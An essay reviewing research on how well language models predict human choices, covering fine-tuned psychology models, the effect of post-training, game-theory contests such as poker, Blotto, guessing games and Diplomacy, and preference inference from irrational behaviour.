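Without the instructions, average R across 27 experiments fell to 0.84. It fell to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points". It was −0.26 when they left only the person's past choices and a minimal list of the available keys. The models therefore relied heavily on what the participant had seen. The earlier result for past choices held on the two experiments of this kind that Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average across the larger set.

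Scores below zero call for caution because nobody had trained the models on stripped transcripts, and an unfamiliar format can make a model confidently wrong. The scores show that these models weren't relying on past choices alone, but they don't show that past choices contain little information, since a model trained only on past choices might do much better.

A second test shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. Each trio was independent of the last, so the order should make no difference, and shuffling it barely changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. In another experiment, people chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. The order therefore carried information, and shuffling it did change the predictions.

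### A ceiling on familiar ground

Oh and Gobet scored their models by negative log-likelihood, which, unlike simple accuracy, penalizes overconfidence. It averages minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gave to each choice a person actually made, so lower is better and zero would mean certainty about every choice. A forecaster who gives each of two options a 50% chance scores 0.693. For the woman who picks option A 70% of the time at random, a forecaster who gives A a 70% chance scores 0.611, the best possible long-run result. One who gives A a 90% chance scores 0.765, worse than the 50% forecast, even though A is her more frequent choice.

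To compare model sizes fairly, Oh and Gobet focused on eight of the fourteen models, five built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and three on Llama. The "familiar" experiments in the table come from Psych-101, but with new participants. The eighteen new experiments come from a later collection.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight fine-tuned models | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst of the eight | 0.537 | 1.033 |
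| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |
| Gain from ten times the size, Qwen | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Gain from ten times the size, Llama | 0.026 | 0.172 |

On familiar experiments, the models performed almost equally well. The best one gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 60% (a geometric average), and the worst gave them 58%. Oh and Gobet's own reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 0.524, in the middle of the group. Each doubling of the training set also improved the 14-billion-parameter model's score by less than the one before (0.016, then 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008).

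The scores look as if the models have reached a noise ceiling, and Oh and Gobet propose using small models of this kind to estimate the ceiling for experiments that Psych-101 covers. If they're right, most of what remains unpredicted in those experiments is randomness, and a psychologist whose theory scores 0.60 knows roughly how much is left to explain. But they acknowledge that the shared limit could come from their training method, since all their models learned by predicting the next choice with a small set of added parameters. A ceiling estimated from predictors can only give an upper bound on the randomness, because someone may always build a better predictor.

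On new experiments the spread is almost nine times as wide, and the larger models are clearly better, with no sign of levelling off. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat an ordinary 14-billion-parameter model with no training on experiments. Fine-tuning a small model taught it a lot about 160 experiments but rather little about how people behave in other situations. This matters more for the popular argument than the ceiling does. Prediction becomes difficult when the situation changes, and larger models handle the change better, which you would not expect if the difficulty were simply human randomness.

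### Assistants that expect too much of people

Most people who use AI use an assistant such as ChatGPT, not a model trained on psychology experiments. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested how well five models from 2024 predict human choices without special training. They gave the models the same 9,831 gambling problems and asked what a human participant would choose. When GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices.

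A forecast that everyone will follow the rule is very poor, with a mean squared error of 0.258. Forecasting a 50–50 split on every problem would have been more accurate. No real share can be more than 50 percentage points from 50%, so the mean squared error of that forecast can't exceed 0.25.

GPT-4o's predictions reached the 0.94 correlation with the rule only when it reasoned step by step. When it answered immediately, that correlation was only 0.28, and the correlation with people's actual choices was also lower, at 0.48 compared with 0.61 after reasoning. The immediate answers were erratic in ways that differed from people's choices. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely.

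Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160, partly because the reasoned answers were the same every time. If 70% of people choose a gamble, a forecast of 100% correctly identifies the more popular option but is off by 30 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and these predictions were less rational and closer to the human participants' actual choices.

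People overrate each other's rationality too. In a 2017 experiment that Liu and colleagues reused, participants saw which of several sets of objects someone had chosen and judged what that person liked. Their judgments fitted the assumption that the chooser had acted rationally, and GPT-4o's judgments in the same cases correlated with theirs at 0.97. Asking people whether a chatbot behaves like a human is therefore a weak test, because they make the same mistake it does. The experiment also gives little support to the assumption, often made in the popular argument, that people intuitively grasp each other's irrationality. But participants weren't asked to predict choices in the gambles, so we don't know whether they would have done better than GPT-4o.

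### What post-training changes

All the models Liu and colleagues tested were old by 2026, and better ones might not make the same error. Comparing older and newer models can't show why the error arose, because they differ in size, data and training all at once. A cleaner comparison is between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the assistant its developer made from it through post-training. This further training teaches a model to follow instructions or reason its way to correct answers.

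Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. It is about three and a half times the size of Psych-101 and covers a wider range of ages and nationalities. They then scored models from three openly available families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, on the probability each model gave to people's actual responses.

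The base model predicted people better than its post-trained version in almost every pairing. Post-training to follow instructions worsened predictions by 0.11 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.14 for post-training to reason and 0.07 for post-training to handle images. These effects are small. With a gap of 0.14, if one response were drawn at random from each model, the post-trained model would have the larger error about 54% of the time. The result is convincing because it is so consistent across model families and sizes.

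Each new generation of Qwen base models, which are trained to predict text, predicted people better than the last. But instruction training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made the models worse at predicting people, and this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered the models' accuracy, so overconfidence alone can't explain their worse negative log-likelihood. Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers, and negative log-likelihood penalises excess certainty, but that certainty alone would not make them name people's most common answer less often. The losses were largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model picks up human shortcuts and mistakes from text, and that training for correct answers overwrites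 them. They cite *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) among earlier work in which more rational behaviour replaced human-like biases after post-training.

A popular remedy is to give the model a persona by telling it the age, sex, nationality or education of the person it should imitate. Binz and colleagues put such details before each transcript, along with any available clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results. Predictions got better or worse by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Personas may still make a model's answers resemble a population's more closely, as earlier studies found, but they didn't help predict individuals' choices. Ruggeri and colleagues had already found that age, sex and income poorly predict which gamble a person will choose, so these details may have held little useful information. Yet personas didn't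 help in studies of child and adolescent development either, where age is known to matter. Perhaps the transcript already reveals most of what a persona would add, since by the middle of a session it includes dozens of that person's choices.

### More human tastes, more rational beliefs

Another recent study appears to support the opposite conclusion. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic psychology questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Six questions concerned preferences. One pair describes the same final sums of money first as gains and then as losses, and most people choose the sure thing in the first version and the gamble in the second, as they do in the disease problem. The other ten concerned beliefs, where the rational answer follows from the laws of probability.

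On questions about preferences, larger and newer models answered more like people. Anthropic's Claude 2 matched the typical human answer on one question out of six, the small Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the large Claude 3 Opus on four. On questions about beliefs, larger and newer models answered more rationally. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. In a forecasting task, smaller models made a common human error, expecting movements in a fluctuating series of numbers to last longer than they do, but their larger counterparts mostly didn't.

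The two studies agree on beliefs. Binz and colleagues found some of their largest losses in reasoning, where training for correct answers should remove the most human error. On preferences, the studies measured different things. Binz and colleagues measured how well a model predicted particular people over millions of responses, while Bini and colleagues recorded what a model chose for itself on six questions. With so few questions, three extra human-like answers are enough to make a trend. The questions are also famous, so a larger model may have read more about how people answer them.

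Bini and colleagues conjecture that post-training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human, because raters reward answers they like. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, since their newer models differed from the older ones in many other ways. The comparison of base models with their own post-trained versions does isolate it, and across many kinds of experiment post-training made behaviour less human. Feedback from raters may still make a few tastes more human while making behaviour as a whole less so. Bini and colleagues' "advanced" models also date from 2023 and 2024, so neither their results nor those of Liu and colleagues describe the assistants of 2026.

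### The people or the training objective?

Language models predict people's choices better when they are trained to do so, which would be unlikely if human behaviour were beyond the reach of machine learning. Centaur is an ordinary language model that was trained further with only the target changed, from helpful and correct answers to the answers people actually gave. When Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments in Psych-201 that it had not trained on, it predicted people better than before its fine-tuning by 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That gain is about twice as large as the drop in predictive accuracy that post-training for reasoning causes.

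Step-by-step reasoning can improve predictions of human choices, although it made GPT-4o's forecasts worse. Oh and Gobet describe a 2025 experiment in which Zhu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter assistant for using reasoning to predict the percentage of people who had chosen each gamble in choices13k. Its predictions improved, partly because of the reasoning. An assistant trained to solve problems works out a gamble's expected value, but rewarding it for matching people's choices encourages it to consider what people do.

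The two objectives conflict only if a model can't tell which one applies. An assistant should give the right answer when it helps with a statistics exercise, but when it advises a shop on prices, it should expect customers to get such sums wrong. People can switch between the two to some extent. The 2024 assistants mostly failed to, even when Liu and colleagues asked them what a human would choose, and the widening gap between base and post-trained Qwen models suggests that developers haven't made it a priority. It is harder to establish whether the large commercial models have the same weakness, because their developers seldom release the base versions needed for the comparison.

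The popular argument is right that irrationality makes human choices harder to predict. If everyone took the gamble with the higher expected value, a one-line program would predict every choice without any training data. Because they don't, Peterson and colleagues needed thousands of problems to predict the majority's choice 85% of the time. Irrationality isn't the only reason a forecaster needs data, since perfectly consistent people can have any attitude to risk, and the forecaster would have to learn it. Collecting the data was still practical. One research group collected the gambles, and for Psych-201, researchers answered a public call by sending in experiments they had already run.

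Some of the necessary data has never been collected, and changing the training objective won't supply it. Nearly everything in these collections comes from short, artificial tasks in which a participant reads some text and presses a key. Researchers can't follow a participant from one experiment to another, so they can't tell how well a person's choices among gambles would predict her behaviour in, say, a negotiation. Oh and Gobet believe that measuring how predictable individuals are requires data on the same people across many tasks.

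## When does success depend on predicting other people's errors?

Tasks that involve people do not always require a machine to predict what those people will do, although the popular argument also assumes that they do. The need for prediction depends largely on how far the machine and the people share the same goal. Poker programs have beaten professionals without any model of the professionals' mistakes. But programs that cooperated very well with copies of themselves have done badly with human partners, because their strategies relied on a partner who played the same way.

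### A guarantee against any opponent

Suppose Clara and Ben each put $50 into a pot. Ben holds a king. Clara is equally likely to draw an ace, which beats the king, or a queen, which loses to it, and only she sees her card. She can bet another $100, or decline and let the higher card take the pot. If she bets, Ben can call by matching her $100 and comparing cards, or fold and give up the pot.

Clara should always bet with an ace. The hard decision is how often to bluff with a queen. The table shows her average winnings per hand, counting the pot and any extra money she wins from Ben, minus any bet she loses.

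| Clara bluffs with a queen | Ben always calls | Ben calls half the time | Ben always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $100 | $75 | $50 |
| Half the time | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| Always | $50 | $75 | $100 |

If she bluffs half the time, Ben can't change her average winnings by calling more or less often. Suppose he calls with probability c. She collects an average of 100 + 100c dollars with an ace and 50 − 100c dollars with a queen. The average of the two is $75 for any value of c. She put in $50, so her average profit is $25 per hand. Ben can keep her from averaging more than that by calling half the time. If they swap roles after every hand, a player who uses the equilibrium strategy in both roles will at least break even on average.

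John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss works this way. Let x and y be the two players' strategies, which may include random choices, and let U(x, y) be the first player's average winnings. Then

maxₓ minᵧ U(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ U(x, y).

The left side is the most the first player can secure against an opponent who responds perfectly, and the right side is the least the second player can hold her to. Because the two are equal, an equilibrium strategy secures at least that amount against anybody. This minimax guarantee holds however irrationally the opponent plays, which is also why tossing a coin is safe in matching pennies.

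In Clara's game, Ben's mistakes cost him nothing as long as she sticks to the equilibrium. But in full-scale poker, many mistakes, such as paying to stay in with hopeless cards or folding a hand that can't lose, do cost money against an equilibrium player. An equilibrium program therefore profits from human errors without predicting them.

Researchers have built such programs. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, which plays two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes. It learned by playing against itself, and even a perfect opponent would win an average of less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand against it. Two years later, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played four professionals at a version in which players choose their bet sizes. It won $1,766,250 in chips over 120,000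 hands, or about $14.70 a hand with a big blind of $100.

The professionals spent their evenings looking for weaknesses in Libratus. Overnight, the program calculated better responses to the bet sizes that they had used most often and that its strategy covered poorly. It improved its own play without modeling when a tired or angry player would make mistakes. Poker is the popular example of a game about reading people, so this counts against the idea that a machine must understand human irrationality before it can compete with humans.

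### What a forecast adds

A good forecast can raise Clara's winnings above the guaranteed $75 a hand. If Ben calls every bet, she can stop bluffing and collect $100. But if he notices and starts folding, she will collect only $50. To exploit an opponent's habit, a player usually has to accept a lower guarantee.

An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected score, but winning a tournament can take more than that. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide a budget between several battlefields. In their version, each entrant split 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the duel. Every entry played every other entry. Someone who drew an entry at random from an equilibrium mix could expect at least half the available points. The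 winner of the last tournament, which had 207 human entries and 207 from language models, took 357 points out of 413, or 86%. To score that high, an entrant has to choose an allocation that beats what most other entrants choose.

Humans took all top ten places in that tournament and won an average of 4.63 states per duel, compared with 4.37 for the models. Many models split their trips almost evenly or used the same few numbers as other models. Of the numbers they assigned to states, 43% ended in a 1, compared with 19% for the human entries.

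Scores varied widely among Dagaev and colleagues' models, which ranged from GPT-5 down to a Llama model with only a billion parameters. Each duel was worth one point, so the models' reported scores imply that the average human entry earned about 238 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, Grok 4 averaged 291, GPT-5 averaged 277 and o3 averaged 268. The best models of 2025 therefore did better than the average human entrant, but no model came near the best humans. The entrants were recruited through economists' social media, and more than half had a background in science, mathematics or computing.

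The successful humans don't seem to have relied on studying their opponents either. Dagaev and colleagues let people submit a new allocation for each tournament, and most people changed theirs little when models joined the field. One allocation (4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5, 13) won the first two tournaments and came fourth in the last. It follows a pattern that beats most reasonable allocations, with many trips to five states and a few to each of the others to win them from anyone who has abandoned them.

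Forecasts of individual behaviour matter more when someone wants to steer a person. Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan showed how this can work in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). They trained a neural network to predict people's next choices in a simple game, trained a second program to manipulate that simulated player, and then tested the second program on real people. In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and the program set in advance which choices would be rewarded. It had to assign the same number of rewards to each square, but it was trained to make people favour one of them.

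The program placed the favoured square's rewards on turns when the person was likely to choose it. It used up the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so would miss them. People chose the favoured square about 70% of the time. In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another. The program increased their mistakes by almost a quarter just by choosing the order of the symbols.

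Someone who chose squares by tossing a coin would have picked the favoured one half the time, whatever the program did. The program could steer people because they responded to rewards in a regular way, and repeating a choice that was rewarded is hardly irrational. Someone who wants to exploit people can therefore use their sensible behaviour as well as their errors, provided it is regular, and only truly random behaviour protects against this.

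### Three at the table

Von Neumann's guarantee doesn't extend to games with three or more players. In one such game, three friends each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, she pays them $1 each, and if all three match, nobody pays. When all three toss coins, each has a one-in-four chance of losing $2 and a one-in-two chance of winning $1, so each breaks even on average. This is an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing her strategy alone.

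Now suppose two of the friends always show heads. The third, still tossing her coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses $1 a round on average. The others may not be cheating; they may both just like heads. If she noticed the pattern, she could show heads too and lose nothing. Her equilibrium strategy protected her only while the others played theirs, so with three players she has a reason to predict what the others will do, even if their reasons are silly.

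A program can still win without a guarantee. In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against groups of five professionals and won by about five big blinds per hundred hands. It too had learned by playing copies of itself, without human data, and it didn't adjust to individual opponents. Perhaps this worked because six-player poker is enough like the two-player game, since the rules forbid players to team up and most hands soon come down to two people.

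### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The number-guessing game shows much more clearly how ignoring other people's errors can hurt a player. Everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 67. If everyone realises this and picks 67 or less, the target can't exceed 44. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit towards 0, and if everyone picks 0, nobody can gain by changing only their own number.

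Real players stop after a step or two. Economists describe this with level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. Level-0 players pick at random and average 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1 and chooses 22, and a level-3 player chooses 15. In the economist Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, students averaged 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. Someone who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen 0 would have lost to anyone who thought exactly two steps ahead.

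In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five language models play this game and fifteen variants, 50 times each. They described the opponents from the original experiments to the models, which mostly chose lower numbers than people had in those experiments. HSE University concluded in a press release on the paper, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, that the models often play "too smart" and lose.

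The published averages lead to a different conclusion. The table shows how far each average guess was from the target that the students' guesses produced, both in this game and in Nagel's other version, where the target was half the average.

| | Average guess, two-thirds game | Distance from target (24.5) | Average guess, one-half game | Distance from target (13.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 36.7 | 12.2 | 27.1 | 13.5 |
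| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 2.2 | 19.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 2.5 | 20.4 | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 8.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 21.7 | 2.0 | 11.5 |

In the two-thirds game, four of the five models were closer to the target than the students' average was, and in the one-half game all five were. Only Llama 4 Maverick fits the description of a player that loses by reasoning further than the other players. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations. It classed 487 of Llama's 800 as reasoning all the way to the equilibrium, and 688 of Claude Sonnet 4's 800 as stopping after a finite number of steps greater than one.

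However, the distance from the target doesn't show how often a model would win. The closest guess wins, so the average player in a group of 18 wins once in 18 games. With 17 other guesses, somebody will probably land within a few points of the target, so a guess that misses by eight will seldom win, even though it is better than the typical student's. Alekseenko and colleagues didn't calculate how often each model would have won. The press release may therefore be right that the models would often lose, but nearly all the other players would too.

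The models' instructions also make the comparison harder to interpret. They told each model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence. A model that took this literally was partly impersonating a student, so its answer isn't purely a forecast of what students do. The answers also depended on the wording. When Alekseenko and colleagues rewrote the instructions with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average in the two-thirds game rose from 22 to 34 and Gemini's fell from 15 to 7. With the new wording, three of the five models were closer to the target than the students were.

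The models adjusted their play to their opponents. In the two-thirds game, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 8 against people with high scores on a test of careful thinking and 28 against people with low scores. In a three-player variant, all five models chose higher numbers against angry opponents than against calm ones, which is consistent with the higher numbers angry people choose in this game. Four of the five also raised their numbers against sad opponents, although sadness had made little difference to people's play. The models partly captured how emotion changes people's choices, but most of them overestimated the effect of sadness.

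Attendees at game theory conferences guessed about 19 on average, which put the target near 12.7. Against this group, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini guessed too high, at 20.5 and 21.6. A guess of 0 would have missed by nearly 13, although the press release suggests that numbers close to 0 typically win against such players.

When only two people play, the lower number always wins. If they choose 10 and 40, for example, two-thirds of the average is about 17, which is closer to 10. A player who chooses 0 therefore can't lose and doesn't need to predict the other player's choice. All five models made a logical mistake in this version of the game. None of their explanations included the fact that 0 is safe against every opponent, and their average choices against first-year students ranged from 19 to 26. Humans did little better in an earlier experiment, in which only 10% of undergraduates and 37% of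 people at conferences on decision-making chose 0.

People also misjudge machines. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the three-person game for money, against other students and against ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose 29 on average against each other and 23 against the chatbots, and those who chose 0 against the chatbots often said they expected the chatbots to reason well. Both chatbots, which were 2023 models, had picked 50. The mistake lost the students no money, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. A player can badly misjudge her opponents and still win when many different choices would beat them.

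*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on records of games that people had played online. It showed each model the earlier rounds of a game, asked for its next number, and checked whether that number would have won. The best models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, won 17% of the time. Claude Opus 5 won 16%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10%. How good 17% is depends on the size of the groups, because a player of average skill would win about a tenth of the time in a group of ten and a third of the time in a group of three.

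The differences between models are still informative. GPT-4.1, an older model that answers without reasoning at length, won clearly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a gap that large over 1,000 rounds is very unlikely to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues also compared models' opening moves with people's. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers would have to shift by about 35 points on average to match the human ones, and Opus 5's by about 19. A player who always opened with 0 would be about as far off as GPT-5.6 Sol if people averaged in the mid-thirties, as Nagel's students did. This suggests some of the strongest reasoning models of 2026 still start from the equilibrium, much as the assistants in Liu and colleagues' study started from expected value.

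Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices in psychology experiments, won only 4% of its rounds. A model that imitates a typical player will usually choose a typical number, but the winning number is two-thirds of that. To win, a player has to predict what the others will choose and then choose a lower number.

### Bargains and alliances

In most dealings between people, interests partly conflict and partly overlap. The ultimatum game is the standard simple example. One player proposes how to split 100 tokens, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about tokens would accept a single one, so the equilibrium proposal is to keep 99. In practice, proposers typically offer between 40 and 50, and responders often refuse very low offers. If everyone accepts an offer of 40, proposing to keep 99 earns more on average only if more than about 61% of responders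 would accept the single token. Refusing free tokens may be irrational by one standard, but a proposer who ignores that possibility will often get nothing.

Affonso used this game and 37 others to test 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). The models played competitive games in broadly similar ways, but their rates of cooperation differed by a factor of 48. When a repeated game had a known last round, the models stopped cooperating in that round, as selfish players should under the standard theory.

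Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the opposite in smaller models. Four players each received 20 tokens a round and could put any number into a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid every player 0.4 tokens, so contributing one cost the giver 0.6 but gave the group 1.6. People in such games start by giving about half and cut back over the rounds as they see others holding back. The models kept their contributions steady or raised them, even when told that a round was the last. Teo argues that the type of game sets a model's depth of reasoning, which then stays fixed. The paper is a working draft by an independent researcher and covers only one family of models from 2024, so it can't settle the disagreement. But both patterns would be a handicap with human partners, who tend to give when others give.

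The board game Diplomacy has provided the clearest evidence on how much human data matters when players need allies. Seven players write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Nobody can get far without support from others, who may betray them. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained a program entirely by self-play on a version of the game without conversation. In a two-player variant it reached superhuman strength, as von Neumann's theorem suggested it might. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced a program that played well with copies of itself, but its style didn't fit with that of programs trained on human games because it had learned conventions they didn't follow.

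A year later Bakhtin and colleagues kept the self-play but tied it to human habits. They first trained a network to imitate people's moves. During self-play the program then chose each move a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the chance that a human would make the move, Q(a) is the program's estimate of the move's value, and λ sets how closely it sticks to human play. Say people make move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the program judges B to be better by one unit. With λ = 1 it plays B 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.25 it plays B 86% of the time. It will depart from human custom, but only where it sees enough to gain.

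In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, two versions of this program ranked first and third. Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero combined a similar method with a language model that negotiated in English. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. Diplomacy players bluff, sulk and take revenge, and a model of their usual behavior was enough to handle this. These systems needed human data, so the popular argument's premise about prediction holds for games of this kind.

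### Partners who make mistakes

Prediction matters no less when two players want exactly the same thing, because a partner's blunder can ruin the result for both. The minimax guarantee doesn't apply here, since it only keeps an opponent's blunder in a two-player contest from pushing an equilibrium player below her floor. Micah Carroll and colleagues made this argument in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) and tested it with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen, put onions in a pot, and score points for each soup they deliver.

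One of the kitchens is a narrow ring around a counter, so the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction. Either direction works. A program that trains with a copy of itself can settle on one direction and never learn to handle a partner going the other way. Carroll and colleagues found that programs trained like this scored very well together and much worse with people. They then trained a network to imitate players from recorded human games and used it as a training partner. The resulting programs generally did better with real people, although the imitation was rather crude.

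DJ Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind replied in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained several programs separately by self-play, so that each developed its own conventions, and saved copies from early, middle and late in training, which ranged from clumsy to skilled. Then they trained one more program to cooperate with all of these copies. Human participants scored higher with this program than with one trained with imitations of human players, and preferred it as a partner.

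The result separates predicting errors from coping with them, which the popular argument conflates. The program had never been exposed to human errors and could not predict them, but it had been paired with enough incompetent and peculiar partners to cope when something unexpected happened. In a kitchen, coping mostly means watching what the other cook is doing and working around it. Being able to recover from a mistake a second later can replace predicting it, provided that the mistake is visible and has minor consequences.

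Kunal Jha and colleagues extended this work in 2025 by keeping a single training partner but generating billions of different kitchen layouts. A program can't memorise a routine for a kitchen it will never see again, so it has to learn general habits such as getting out of the way. In tests with real people, their program cooperated better than programs trained with the leading alternative methods. Breadth of experience made dealing with people easier here, although the popular argument treats it as the hard part of general intelligence. But Overcooked is a simple game, and its cooks can't lie, take offence or leave.

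Language models have had trouble with a much simpler kind of cooperation. Elif Akata and colleagues tested it in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), using a game in which two players prefer different options but would both rather choose the same one than not. Suppose a match gives 10 points to the player who gets her favourite and 7 to the other, and a mismatch gives nothing. People often settle into taking turns, which earns each of them an average of 8.5 points a round. OpenAI's GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. Against a partner who takes turns, this produces a match only every other round, so GPT-4 averages 5 points a round.

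When asked only to predict the partner's choices, GPT-4 picked up the alternation within a few rounds, but it didn't adjust to the pattern when it played. It began to take turns when Akata and colleagues made it state a prediction before each move. In the version of the study published in 2025, the same instruction also improved its coordination with human players. The alternating partner was fair, consistent and easy to predict, so human irrationality can't explain why GPT-4 did badly.

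## Does irrationality hide what people want?

An assistant can predict what its user will do and still not know how to help. Suppose Lena sets an alarm for six every night and presses snooze until seven every morning. After watching her for a week, an assistant could predict what she will do tomorrow, but it still wouldn't know whether to find her a louder alarm or cancel the one she has. If it only imitated her, it would press snooze too, even if that was a mistake. Irrationality might therefore make general intelligence harder even where behaviour is easy to predict, because people's mistakes could hide their aims.

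Some of what people call irrational is not a mistake. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AGI will know*, gives the example of a street that matters to someone because he met his wife there. One reader replied that the post confused being bad at getting what you want with wanting complicated things. The assistant may need a lot of data to learn of an attachment to a street, but that attachment is one of the aims it is trying to find.

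### Working backwards from choices

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a simple plan for a helpful machine in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital. The machine would observe what the user says and does, infer the user's preferences, and then try to satisfy them. The technical version of inferring preferences is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function based on observed behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function that scores actions or outcomes and looks for behaviour that earns a high score.

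To solve it, an observer needs some account of how people get from wanting to doing. The standard one is noisy rationality, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with the exponential of its value:

P(a) = e^(β·v(a)) / Σ e^(β·v(b)).

Here v(a) is the value of option a to the chooser, and the sum runs over all the options. With two options, this is the formula Peterson and colleagues used for gambles, with β in place of their consistency constant, η. When β is zero, the chooser picks at random, and as β grows, she approaches perfect rationality.

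Suppose an assistant thinks it equally likely that Omar values soup one unit more than salad or one unit less, and β is 1. If he prefers soup, he will order it 73% of the time, and otherwise 27% of the time. One order of soup therefore raises the probability that he prefers soup from 50% to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. If he then orders salad, the probability falls back to 73%. An observer who assumed perfect rationality could not explain the salad, since a man with fixed tastes who never erred would order the same thing every time.

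Under the formula, people can make mistakes, but they make serious ones less often than minor ones and don't err consistently in one direction. Lena's behaviour doesn't fit this if she really wants to get up at six, because she makes the same mistake every day.

### Five explanations of one habit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. They split the person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense and errors. The observer knows only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer R and p from it.

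Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. In Lena's case they include these:

| What Lena wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To get up at six | Well at night, badly when half asleep |
| To sleep until seven | Well in the morning, badly when she sets the alarm |
| Nothing | She sets the alarm and presses snooze whatever she wants |
| To set the alarm and press snooze, for their own sake | Perfectly |
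| To do anything except those two things | As badly as possible |

Watching Lena on more mornings can't show which explanation is right, because all five predict the same behaviour every day. The last three are Armstrong and Mindermann's own constructions, and they work for any behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with any behaviour, since a planner could ignore the reward function. Guessing wrong may cause a large loss. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Lena's behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst loss any assistant could cause.

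Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably lead to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce Lena's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The three strange explanations are hardly any longer than that program. The fourth row in the table, for example, adds only two instructions, one to score 1 for whatever Lena does and 0 for anything else, and one to pick the highest score. A sensible explanation must also specify which of her actions are errors and how bad they are.

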